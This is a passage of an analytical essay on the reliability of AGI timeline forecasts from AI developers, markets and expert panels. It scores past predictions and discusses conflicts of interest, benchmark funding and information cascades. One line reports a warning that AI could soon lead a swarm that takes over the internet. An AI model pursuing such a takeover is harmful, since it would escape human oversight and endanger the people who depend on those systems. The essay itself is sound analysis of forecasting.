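The size of the analysts' bias can't be used to estimate the bias of AI developers' staff, however. Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts had much the same information, so researchers could treat the gap between them as a measure of bias. AI developers' staff have seen models that nobody else has, so some of the gap between the dates they forecast and those outsiders forecast may come from knowledge.

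*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers. Drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference.

Using 1.27 as a discount for AGI forecasts would be a mistake, because an executive's forecast leaves more room for bias than a drug trial does. A trial has a written plan, a control group and often a regulator who checks it, and the forecast has none of these. But drug sponsors can still get favourable results without reporting a false number, for example by comparing their drug with a weak competitor, and AI developers can do the same by choosing which tests of their models to publish.

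### Actions that cost the speaker something

People who defend insiders' sincerity point to some who acted against their own financial interests. Such an action is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would have been unlikely to take it.

Daniel Kokotajlo passes this test. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, but he couldn't have counted on that. He now leads the AI Futures Project, so predicting early dates has since helped his career, but a research group's salary would have been a poor reason to give up that much money.

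Kokotajlo published a scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so his shares didn't create his belief in short timelines. Giving them up is strong evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't rule out selection, and he is an example of it because he already held that belief when OpenAI hired him.

NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, left before his shares had vested. With a stock-market listing only two months away, he probably gave up a lot. His colleague who put the risk of human extinction above 10% kept his job and so risked much less, but he made the statement while the company was preparing to sell shares, when such remarks were especially unwelcome. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how the company's lawyers would describe such a risk in an offering document. On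 the other hand, Anthropic presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, so an employee there may gain respect for saying such things.

Both men were also talking about danger, and someone can resign over a 10% chance of disaster while expecting AGI in 2040. Suppose 30% of employees who are afraid would give up $2 million to resign, but only 2% of those who aren't would. A resignation then multiplies the odds that the person is afraid by 15. But if people are almost as likely to be afraid when AGI is fifteen years away as when it is five, the resignation barely changes the odds of AGI by 2030.

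Executives' calls for a slowdown are harder to judge. Amodei published his in September, the month before Anthropic filed for its listing, and it risked frightening investors by suggesting slower growth or tighter rules. But he asked for the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt a leading company least, because it could spend less on computing without losing its place. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also be good advertising. KRCU notes that sceptics have criticised Amodei for developing AI rapidly despite his warnings. His essay is reasonable evidence that he thinks powerful systems are coming soon, but much weaker evidence than it would be if Anthropic had stopped alone.

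OpenAI's delayed listing is a similar case. The delay postpones access to a lot of money, including one possible route to Amazon's $35 billion. It also lets OpenAI put off publishing detailed accounts and listing its risks, soon after an embarrassing incident. Altman's decision is therefore weak evidence of when he expects AGI.

Founders may sell shares even if they believe their own forecasts, although someone certain that AGI would multiply the company's value might be expected to hold on. Head Topics reports that Anthropic's senior executives sold about $4.66 billion of shares in April, before the founders sold more in November. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and anyone with nearly all her money in one company has good reason to sell some of it. A person who expects money to matter less after AGI might even sell because she thinks AGI is close.

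### What companies say under legal liability

A company and its directors can owe investors a lot of money if its US registration statement contains a false claim. In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements, but it excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic's prospectus should therefore be more reliable than an interview.

KRCU gives Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 as $1.6 billion. For the same period, Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly from a change in the value of bonds that convert into shares. An executive could have mentioned only the adjusted figure in an interview. Some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in the week after it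 disclosed some of its finances, so accurate disclosure can lower a developer's valuation.

Liability gives developers much less reason to be accurate when they forecast AGI. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it believes that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", more than industrialisation or electricity did. The sentence gives no date, so it is hard to prove wrong. It also begins with "We believe", and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be mistaken. Companies are legally safest if they leave out the year, but that is the information a reader of timelines wants.

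Warnings in a prospectus are also weak evidence of what a company believes. Anthropic's included dozens of pages on risks, including the possibility that people lose control of AI. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports its warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Such warnings protect the company, even though they sound like admissions against interest. Investors who lose money can't easily claim that nobody warned them, so a company that privately thought the risk was tiny might well include the same warnings.

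The State of AI argues that the company still faced a dilemma. Describing the danger as its own staff do would give opponents a signed document to use against it, but playing the danger down would leave a senior researcher publicly contradicting the filing under his own name. Outspoken staff could plausibly make a company's documents more honest in this way. But the article also points out that securities law is meant to protect investors from losing money, and does little about a company that is wrong about extinction.

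### Who pays for the tests

Developers can also influence other people's forecasts by helping to produce the evidence, for example by building or running the benchmarks that many forecasters extrapolate from.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch hadn't told the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and it disclosed the arrangement only on the day of the announcement.

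Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it was keeping a separate set hidden from the company. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This model was different from the one OpenAI had announced, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Someone has to pay mathematicians to write such problems, and AI developers have an obvious reason to do so. But forecasters who saw the jump from 2% to 25% in December couldn't account for OpenAI's role until they learned of it. A jump to 10% would have given them much less reason to predict earlier dates.

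Meta influenced Arena's ranking of AI models without paying to do so. Sarma and colleagues report that it submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed substantially from the version it released. Some Kalshi contracts settle on Arena's ranking, so a developer's choice of which model to submit can decide who wins a bet. Sarma and colleagues also cite research in which independent testers often got much lower scores than developers had reported for the same models, partly because the developers used unusual prompts.

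Sarma and colleagues warn that evidence on AI's role in research comes largely from staff at AI developers, who have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is evidence of this kind, but according to METR, the company's August risk report understated AI's contribution. A company's incentive to exaggerate is therefore not enough to predict the direction of its errors.

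A developer's stake could make its forecasts more accurate in one way, by helping them come true. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving and then became a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. A forecast of early AGI could likewise attract money and researchers and bring AGI closer. But chip makers were planning the next step of a process they already understood. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had, more money may not produce it on schedule.

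### Independent forecasters and their funders

Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. Readers can check for these by asking who pays the forecasters, who gives them access, who could stop them from publishing, and what they believed before they took the job.

METR depends on developers for access, so a harsh report could make the next company less willing to grant it. Developers can also limit what METR publishes, as Anthropic's redactions show. Several researchers left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so readers may want to know when they made a given forecast.

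Many of the others share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given grants to Epoch, the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus, AI Impacts and 80,000 Hours. Reducing the risks of advanced AI is one of its main causes, and that work looks more urgent if AGI is near. Its principal donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These interests would lead a suspicious reader to expect all these groups to forecast early dates for AGI.

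The dates reported by the Forecasting Research Institute (2050) and AI Impacts (2098) don't fit well with the suspicion that a funder who wanted early dates influenced the results. Funding could still influence which questions the groups ask. Survey organisations also have less room to add their own opinions, because they mostly report other people's.

Selection is probably a bigger problem than conflicts of interest. People who think AGI is a century away rarely apply to OpenAI or spend their careers forecasting AGI. Forecasters who write for the public also have an incentive to predict startling dates, which attract more readers. A critic known for calling AI overrated has the opposite incentive and would find it just as embarrassing to change her mind.

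Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own centre at RAND relies partly on gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters, and they state that donors have no influence over the findings. Readers can't verify this directly. They could learn more if forecasters published their shareholdings in AI companies alongside their forecast dates, and the dates they would have given before they started working on AI.

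## How each source has done on AI questions that have resolved

Readers can guess which way a forecaster leans from his shareholdings, but they need his past forecasts to see how far off he tends to be. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Still, enough questions about code, benchmarks and competitions have resolved to roughly compare developers with outsiders.

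### How to keep score

A fair comparison uses forecasts recorded in advance, with criteria clear enough that believers and doubters would agree on the result. It also counts every forecast a person made, which is the hardest condition to meet because people remember a chief executive's boldest predictions and forget the rest.

The Asterisk study scored market prices with the Brier score, which averages (forecast − outcome)² over a set of questions, so lower scores are better. Suppose an enthusiast gives each of ten AI milestones a 90% chance of arriving on time, and six do. Each of those six adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the other four adds 0.81, so his average is 0.33. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The enthusiast does worse, even though most of his milestones arrived on time, because he was far too sure of the others. If a magazine later reports only the six successes,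 his score will appear to be 0.01.

The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who really believes 60% gets the best expected score by saying 60%.

Developers rarely state probabilities, so readers usually can't calculate a Brier score for their predictions. Instead, readers have to check whether the event happened by the stated date and, if it didn't, decide how far to excuse the miss because the speaker hedged.

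### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that journalists often turn the second statement into a firm prediction. Within days, a photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code in a year.

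Amodei's 90% forecast came due in September 2025. He hadn't said whose code he meant, but he was wrong about the software industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded at the six-month mark that the prediction hadn't quite come true. Even Google, which builds its own coding models, was far from 90%. It told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in February 2026 that coding agents wrote about half.

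How much of Anthropic's code AI writes depends on which code one counts. AI writes a larger share of the many scripts that engineers run once and throw away than of merged code, which is code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase.

| Company and date | What counts as code | Share written by AI | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Merged lines | About 50%, though about 90% on some teams | Redwood Research's estimate |
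| Anthropic, October 2025 | Everything useful, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| Google, February 2026 | The company's code | About 50% | Google |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged lines | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, by mid-2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more | Anthropic's leaders |

The May 2026 figure is probably too low. Anthropic says its method misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files generated automatically by other software. But even 14 months after the forecast, the company's official count was still below 90%. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research estimated that a reasonable version of the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true instead of three to six, which now looks about right.

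Amodei was slow to admit that his prediction was wrong. In September 2025, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range in which only the top figure would meet his prediction. In October, he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all its code, Amodei said that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concludes that readers shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, but it does trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check those before publication.

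Redwood Research also estimates how much the miss should count against him as a forecaster. It reads "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. A critic who had put failure at 70% would have given twice as much probability to what happened. Forecasters call that a gain of one bit, or a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who began by trusting the two equally should now put the odds at 2 to 1 that the critic is the better forecaster on such questions, which is a suitably modest penalty for one forecast. Redwood Research thinks its own forecast would have gained slightly more than one bit.

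Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder to the forecast. The blog had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded, without citing a count, that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by March 2026. An evaluator in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei* was harsher, marking the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a useful measure. A reply objected that lines are a fairly natural measure of code. Clear criteria in March 2025 would have prevented this argument.

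Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar prediction in April 2025 that is even harder to score. According to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), he said that "probably" within the next year, AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project. Almost no result would prove him wrong, because he hedged twice and didn't say how to measure a share of "development".

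### Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027

Anthropic made a far more ambitious forecast in the same month, in two versions. In its submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the web post announcing the submission, Anthropic said it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this view to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that October 2024 essay, he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

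The submission's version can hardly turn out false, because it claims only that something could happen by a date, not that it will. Readers of timelines will probably quote the web post's version instead, which could turn out false.

Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. It must also be able to work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a very capable employee would.

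As of December 2026, no released system clearly meets all of this. Anthropic's own evidence from June is mixed. In one of its tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the company also reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and a Nobel laureate needs that judgement at least as much as speed. As of August, Claude did none of Anthropic's AI research fully autonomously, according to the company's automation index.

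Amodei's words also suggest that he thought more powerful systems were still to come. In September 2026, he hoped a slowdown might give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). "Critical levels" may not mean the same as powerful AI, so this isn't quite a retraction.

The forecast is therefore still open, with a deadline of about March 2027 in the web post's wording and the end of 2027 in the submission's. The predicted date looks too early on the public evidence, though Anthropic's unreleased models could change that. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that the company would admit a miss late, or not at all, instead of revising the forecast during 2026. Readers can guard against that by judging the forecast by the conditions Anthropic wrote down in 2025.

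In September, Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months, AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet. That window runs from March to September 2027. If no swarm appears, nobody will be able to tell whether AI lacked the ability or didn't use it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that "We may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. He also called the timetable plausible, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, but gave no probability of meeting it.

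Altman's announcement had given the goal as a job title, without a test for meeting it. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It used the title to mean an AI system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI therefore set the goal, defined it when claiming success, and measured the result itself.

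OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays for work done by AI agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows for this because it includes the phrase "under human direction", but a stricter examiner could reasonably have failed the same system.

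Altman deserves some credit, because he named a month almost a year ahead and OpenAI had something close to what he described by then. But OpenAI's claim of success is weak evidence about his forecasting, because a company that defines success at the end would probably have declared it with a somewhat worse system too.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has predicted when AGI will arrive more often than most people. In July 2020, he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In May 2022, he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. In April 2024, he predicted AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be no later than 2027.

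The first date passed in July 2025 and the third in April 2026. By then, AI was better than any person at some tasks, so one could defend Musk by choosing those tasks. If "smarter" means better across most cognitive work, he was wrong both times. In 2026 he was forecasting about as far ahead as he had in 2024. Someone who always says "within two years" will eventually be right, but that will be very weak evidence that he can forecast well.

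| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, May 2022 | Surprised if no AGI by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, August 2023 | An hour's conversation with AI could be like one with a well-educated person in two or three years | August 2026 | Roughly right, but hedged with "could" |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Wrong |
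| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry; several months too early for Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027, or the end of 2027 | Open; not met in public |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI does "maybe half" of one project's development | April 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Altman, October 2025 | Research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |
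| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | Open; the first date has almost passed |

This list contains mostly predictions that attracted attention, so it doesn't meet the rule about counting every forecast. Amodei's 2023 remark on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast is less famous than his forecast about code, perhaps because it proved more accurate. A developer's lesser-known predictions may well be more accurate than its famous ones.

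### Superforecasters and specialists in 2022

Outside forecasters have left better records of their forecasts, because researchers asked them fixed questions and kept all the answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons, biology and related fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

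Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results that occurred. In the table, "domain experts" are the participants who specialised in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
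| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

With each row treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the domain experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four questions were about systems that improved for the same reasons, so the misses are closer to one error than to four independent ones.

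The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

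However, neither group's typical member beat two simple rules. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules. Still, the result suggests that a reader who wants to predict next year's benchmark score should look at the trend before asking a panel.

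An earlier contest had a similar outcome. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict benchmark results a year ahead. They expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, and it was about 50%. They also underestimated the best MMLU score, by a smaller margin. But they slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering.

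### What researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts asked researchers about specific milestones as well as human-level AI. Scott Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with help from three judges on disputed cases.

The first survey did well. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when each of 32 milestones would have a 50% chance of having been reached. By Alexander's count, they were too early on six and too late on six. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Only one milestone fell outside the range in which they were 90% confident. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by the time of Alexander's count, but it hadn't.

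AI Impacts asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time nine milestones arrived earlier than researchers expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts asked. For example, the researchers expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

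The count of nine to nothing exaggerates the failure, though. The earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could have arrived early but could not yet have been late. The eight extreme misses are better evidence, since at most about three of 32 milestones should arrive before the date by which forecasters gave them a 10% chance of arriving. But one product caused most of those misses, so they aren't eight independent errors. The grading is also debatable, because Alexander counts AI as having matched people at transcribing speech when he scores the 2016 survey but not the 2022 one.

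Researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was about 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022, they expected AI to beat the best *Angry Birds* players first, but it still hadn't beaten them in 2023.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. He calls the extreme version Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years away. If people always choose the same number of years, their dates should move six years between a 2016 survey and a 2022 one, whereas if they have a particular year in mind, the dates shouldn't move unless they learn something new. The typical milestone moved three years. This habit could explain why the first survey looked so good and the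 second so bad. "About six years away" happened to suit many milestones in 2016, but by 2022 some of them were only months away.

AI has since reached some of the hardest milestones decades earlier than the researchers expected. In 2016, they expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult mathematics exam, in 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach this milestone in 2027, which was much closer.

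### The LEAP panel and its questions

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, has a shorter record. Its forecasts cover AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark performance suggests the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute has little reason to say this about its own panel unless it's true.

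One LEAP question is hard to score because of its design. The panel chose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and write a song as good as a record label's. Household robots in this scenario can load a dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected that this minimum is extremely ambitious and that anyone who expected less progress had no option to choose.

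One of the study's authors replied that panelists picked the *best-matching* scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply makes the answers possible to interpret, but calling a scenario "slow" and placing it at the bottom of the scale may still lead people to treat it as the least that could happen. The scale also groups people who expect almost no progress with people who expect a great deal.

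The panel also predicted what share of panelists would later choose each scenario, which is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose a panelist gives a 51% chance to spectacular progress that nobody could deny and a 49% chance to almost none. She expects either nearly everyone or nearly no one to vote for "rapid". Her most likely vote share is therefore 100%, while her average is 51%, and a reader can't tell which number she would report. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. If 30% of the panel votes for "rapid" in 2030, the experts will have predicted the vote quite well, but that won't show whether they gave rapid progress a sensible probability.

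The answer format can matter even more for rare events. In an earlier survey by the same institute, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million.

### Metaculus and real-money markets

Metaculus has a longer record on AI than LEAP does. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. The second advantage is 70% as big as the first, though Alexander describes it as only about half as big. Metaculus users may understand AI less well than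 other subjects, or the site's AI questions may be harder.

The site's AGI questions haven't resolved, but its median date for "weakly general" AI has already moved from April 2026 to 2028. This shows that an outside crowd can be early, though it isn't a serious failure, since a median should be too early half the time.

There is less evidence about how accurate real-money markets have been. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 ended at a tenth of a cent, and OpenAI made no announcement. Traders could easily get the price nearly right on the last day, so scoring them would require prices from months earlier and many similar contracts. Exchanges have settled many bets on release dates and leaderboards, and insiders may have made some of those prices more accurate. Success on these bets would show how well traders track companies' plans, which has little to do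 with how well they would forecast AGI.

### Are developers early and outsiders late?

80,000 Hours describes company leaders as too optimistic but more accurate about recent progress than any other group, and published researchers as too pessimistic. The results of resolved questions are broadly consistent with this. Amodei's forecast about code and Musk's about AGI were too early, while the XPT forecasters, the 2022 survey respondents and apparently the LEAP experts expected benchmark progress to come later than it did.

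However, the two groups were mostly answering different kinds of question. Developers were wrong about broad changes, such as who writes most of the world's code or whether AI is smarter than any person, while the panels were wrong about tests with a fixed set of problems and a clear score. AI companies can train for such tests, and a high score doesn't require anyone else to change how they work. Perhaps any forecaster would tend to predict test results too late and broad changes too early. If so, the pattern would partly result from the questions and would reveal less about the forecasters.

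The best way to separate these explanations would be to ask both groups the same questions at the same time. The XPT comes closest to this. Its domain experts gave the four AI results about two and a half times as much probability as its superforecasters did, so knowing more about AI seems to have helped. But these experts weren't a sample of developers' staff, and they still expected the results much later than they happened.

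A second test would be to check outsiders' forecasts about broad changes. The 2016 survey included three physical tasks, and the predicted date for one had passed when Alexander scored the answers in 2023. Researchers had expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could by 2023. That fits the idea that accuracy depends on the kind of question, but a single task is very weak evidence.

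AGI, by most definitions, is a broad change, so there is some reason to expect that developers' AGI dates will also prove too early. The panels' record on benchmarks is a weaker reason to think their AGI dates are too late, because AI could keep passing tests ahead of schedule and still take a long time to do most jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks progress will most likely be slower than company leaders expect, but maybe only by a few years. The few resolved predictions are compatible with that estimate but too short-term to confirm it.

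### From short questions to AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on the short-term questions that had resolved with their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so choosing the most accurate participants wouldn't have helped a reader decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

The reason may be that people with very different timelines often expect the same results next year. Suppose one person thinks present methods will lead to AGI by 2032, and another thinks they will stall in 2029. The first gives a model an 80% chance of passing some benchmark next year, and the second gives it 70%. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.14. Even five independent successes would less than double the odds in favour of the first person. One failure would change the odds more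 than one success, dividing them by 1.5, because the first person was surer of success.

Long-range forecasts of human-level AI have a discouraging record. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reviewed 95 predictions, dating from 1950 onward, of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years away, no matter when the prediction was made. Predictions whose deadline had passed looked much like those still open. This pattern resembles the fixed distance that Alexander suspects in the surveys, and is what one would expect if people had little information about the date.

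AI Impacts found that a spreadsheet error had produced another of Armstrong and Sotala's results, the often-repeated claim that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. AI Impacts' reanalysis found that people working specifically on AGI had predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers. This difference predates today's AI companies and their share prices, which fits selection into the field better than financial interest.

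The review doesn't show that today's forecasters are equally uninformed, because they have evidence that someone in 1970 lacked, including systems that can hold a conversation or write a program and measured trends to extend. But the many failed predictions show how confident people can be about AGI without good grounds, and nobody has yet shown that the new evidence is enough to predict when AGI will arrive.

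Some slightly longer forecasts will resolve in 2030, including an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, although Hadshar reports that only five domain experts answered. If he does, the experts will have given the result nine times as much probability, but if he doesn't, a reader will learn almost nothing about which group forecasts better, because the superforecasters gave that result 99% and the experts 91%.

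## Combining sources that have influenced one another

Executives, traders and expert panels each know something the others don't, so combining their forecasts may work better than choosing one. Combining works best when forecasters have reached their conclusions separately, which in AI they mostly haven't. A reader who treats ten forecasts as ten separate pieces of evidence can become very confident even when all ten rely on what one person said.

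### How copying hides information

People can all make the same mistake even when each reasons correctly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch imagine people deciding one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has private evidence that is right, say, 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their evidence.

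*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains information cascades with an example in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Ann goes first and adopts because her evidence is favourable. Bob can infer her evidence from her choice. If his is favourable too, he adopts, and if it isn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts. Carol now knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was, which outweighs any unfavourable evidence of her own. She adopts regardless of her own evidence, so her choice reveals nothing about it. The next person therefore faces the same decision as Carol, and a thousand more people can adopt without adding anything to what Ann and Bob revealed.

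The formula in the 1992 paper implies that the group settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. This is only slightly better than someone who ignored everyone else, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If 25 people instead showed each other their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research in which patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. They also explain that a small amount of new public information can reverse a cascade, because the consensus depends on so little evidence.

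AI forecasters usually publish a date or a probability, which is more informative than a yes or a no. But readers rarely know what a forecaster thought before she heard from anyone else, so they can count the same evidence twice. Suppose everyone starts at 50% for AGI by 2035, and Ann finds evidence that doubles the odds. She says 67%. Bob trusts her and also says 67%. Carol treats these as two separate findings, doubles the odds twice and says 80%. Dan hears all three, multiplies the odds by 2, 2 and 4, and says 94%, even though only Ann has looked at any evidence.

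Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people make Carol's mistake. Participants estimated a number from several reports, and some participants were given reports that overlapped. On a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), the median participant scored 0.68. Nearly doubling what people earned lowered the median only to 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median was zero. People can apparently correct for overlap when they can see it, which is a good reason to record which sources have read which others.

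### Who reads whom in AI

Traders read interviews with executives, and some of their contracts pay out based on what executives announce. Executives point to trends measured by outside groups such as METR. Metaculus users change their forecasts when developers release models, and experts can read all of this before answering surveys. A developer's optimism can therefore influence forecasts from markets, Metaculus and expert surveys, so that all four sources appear to agree independently.

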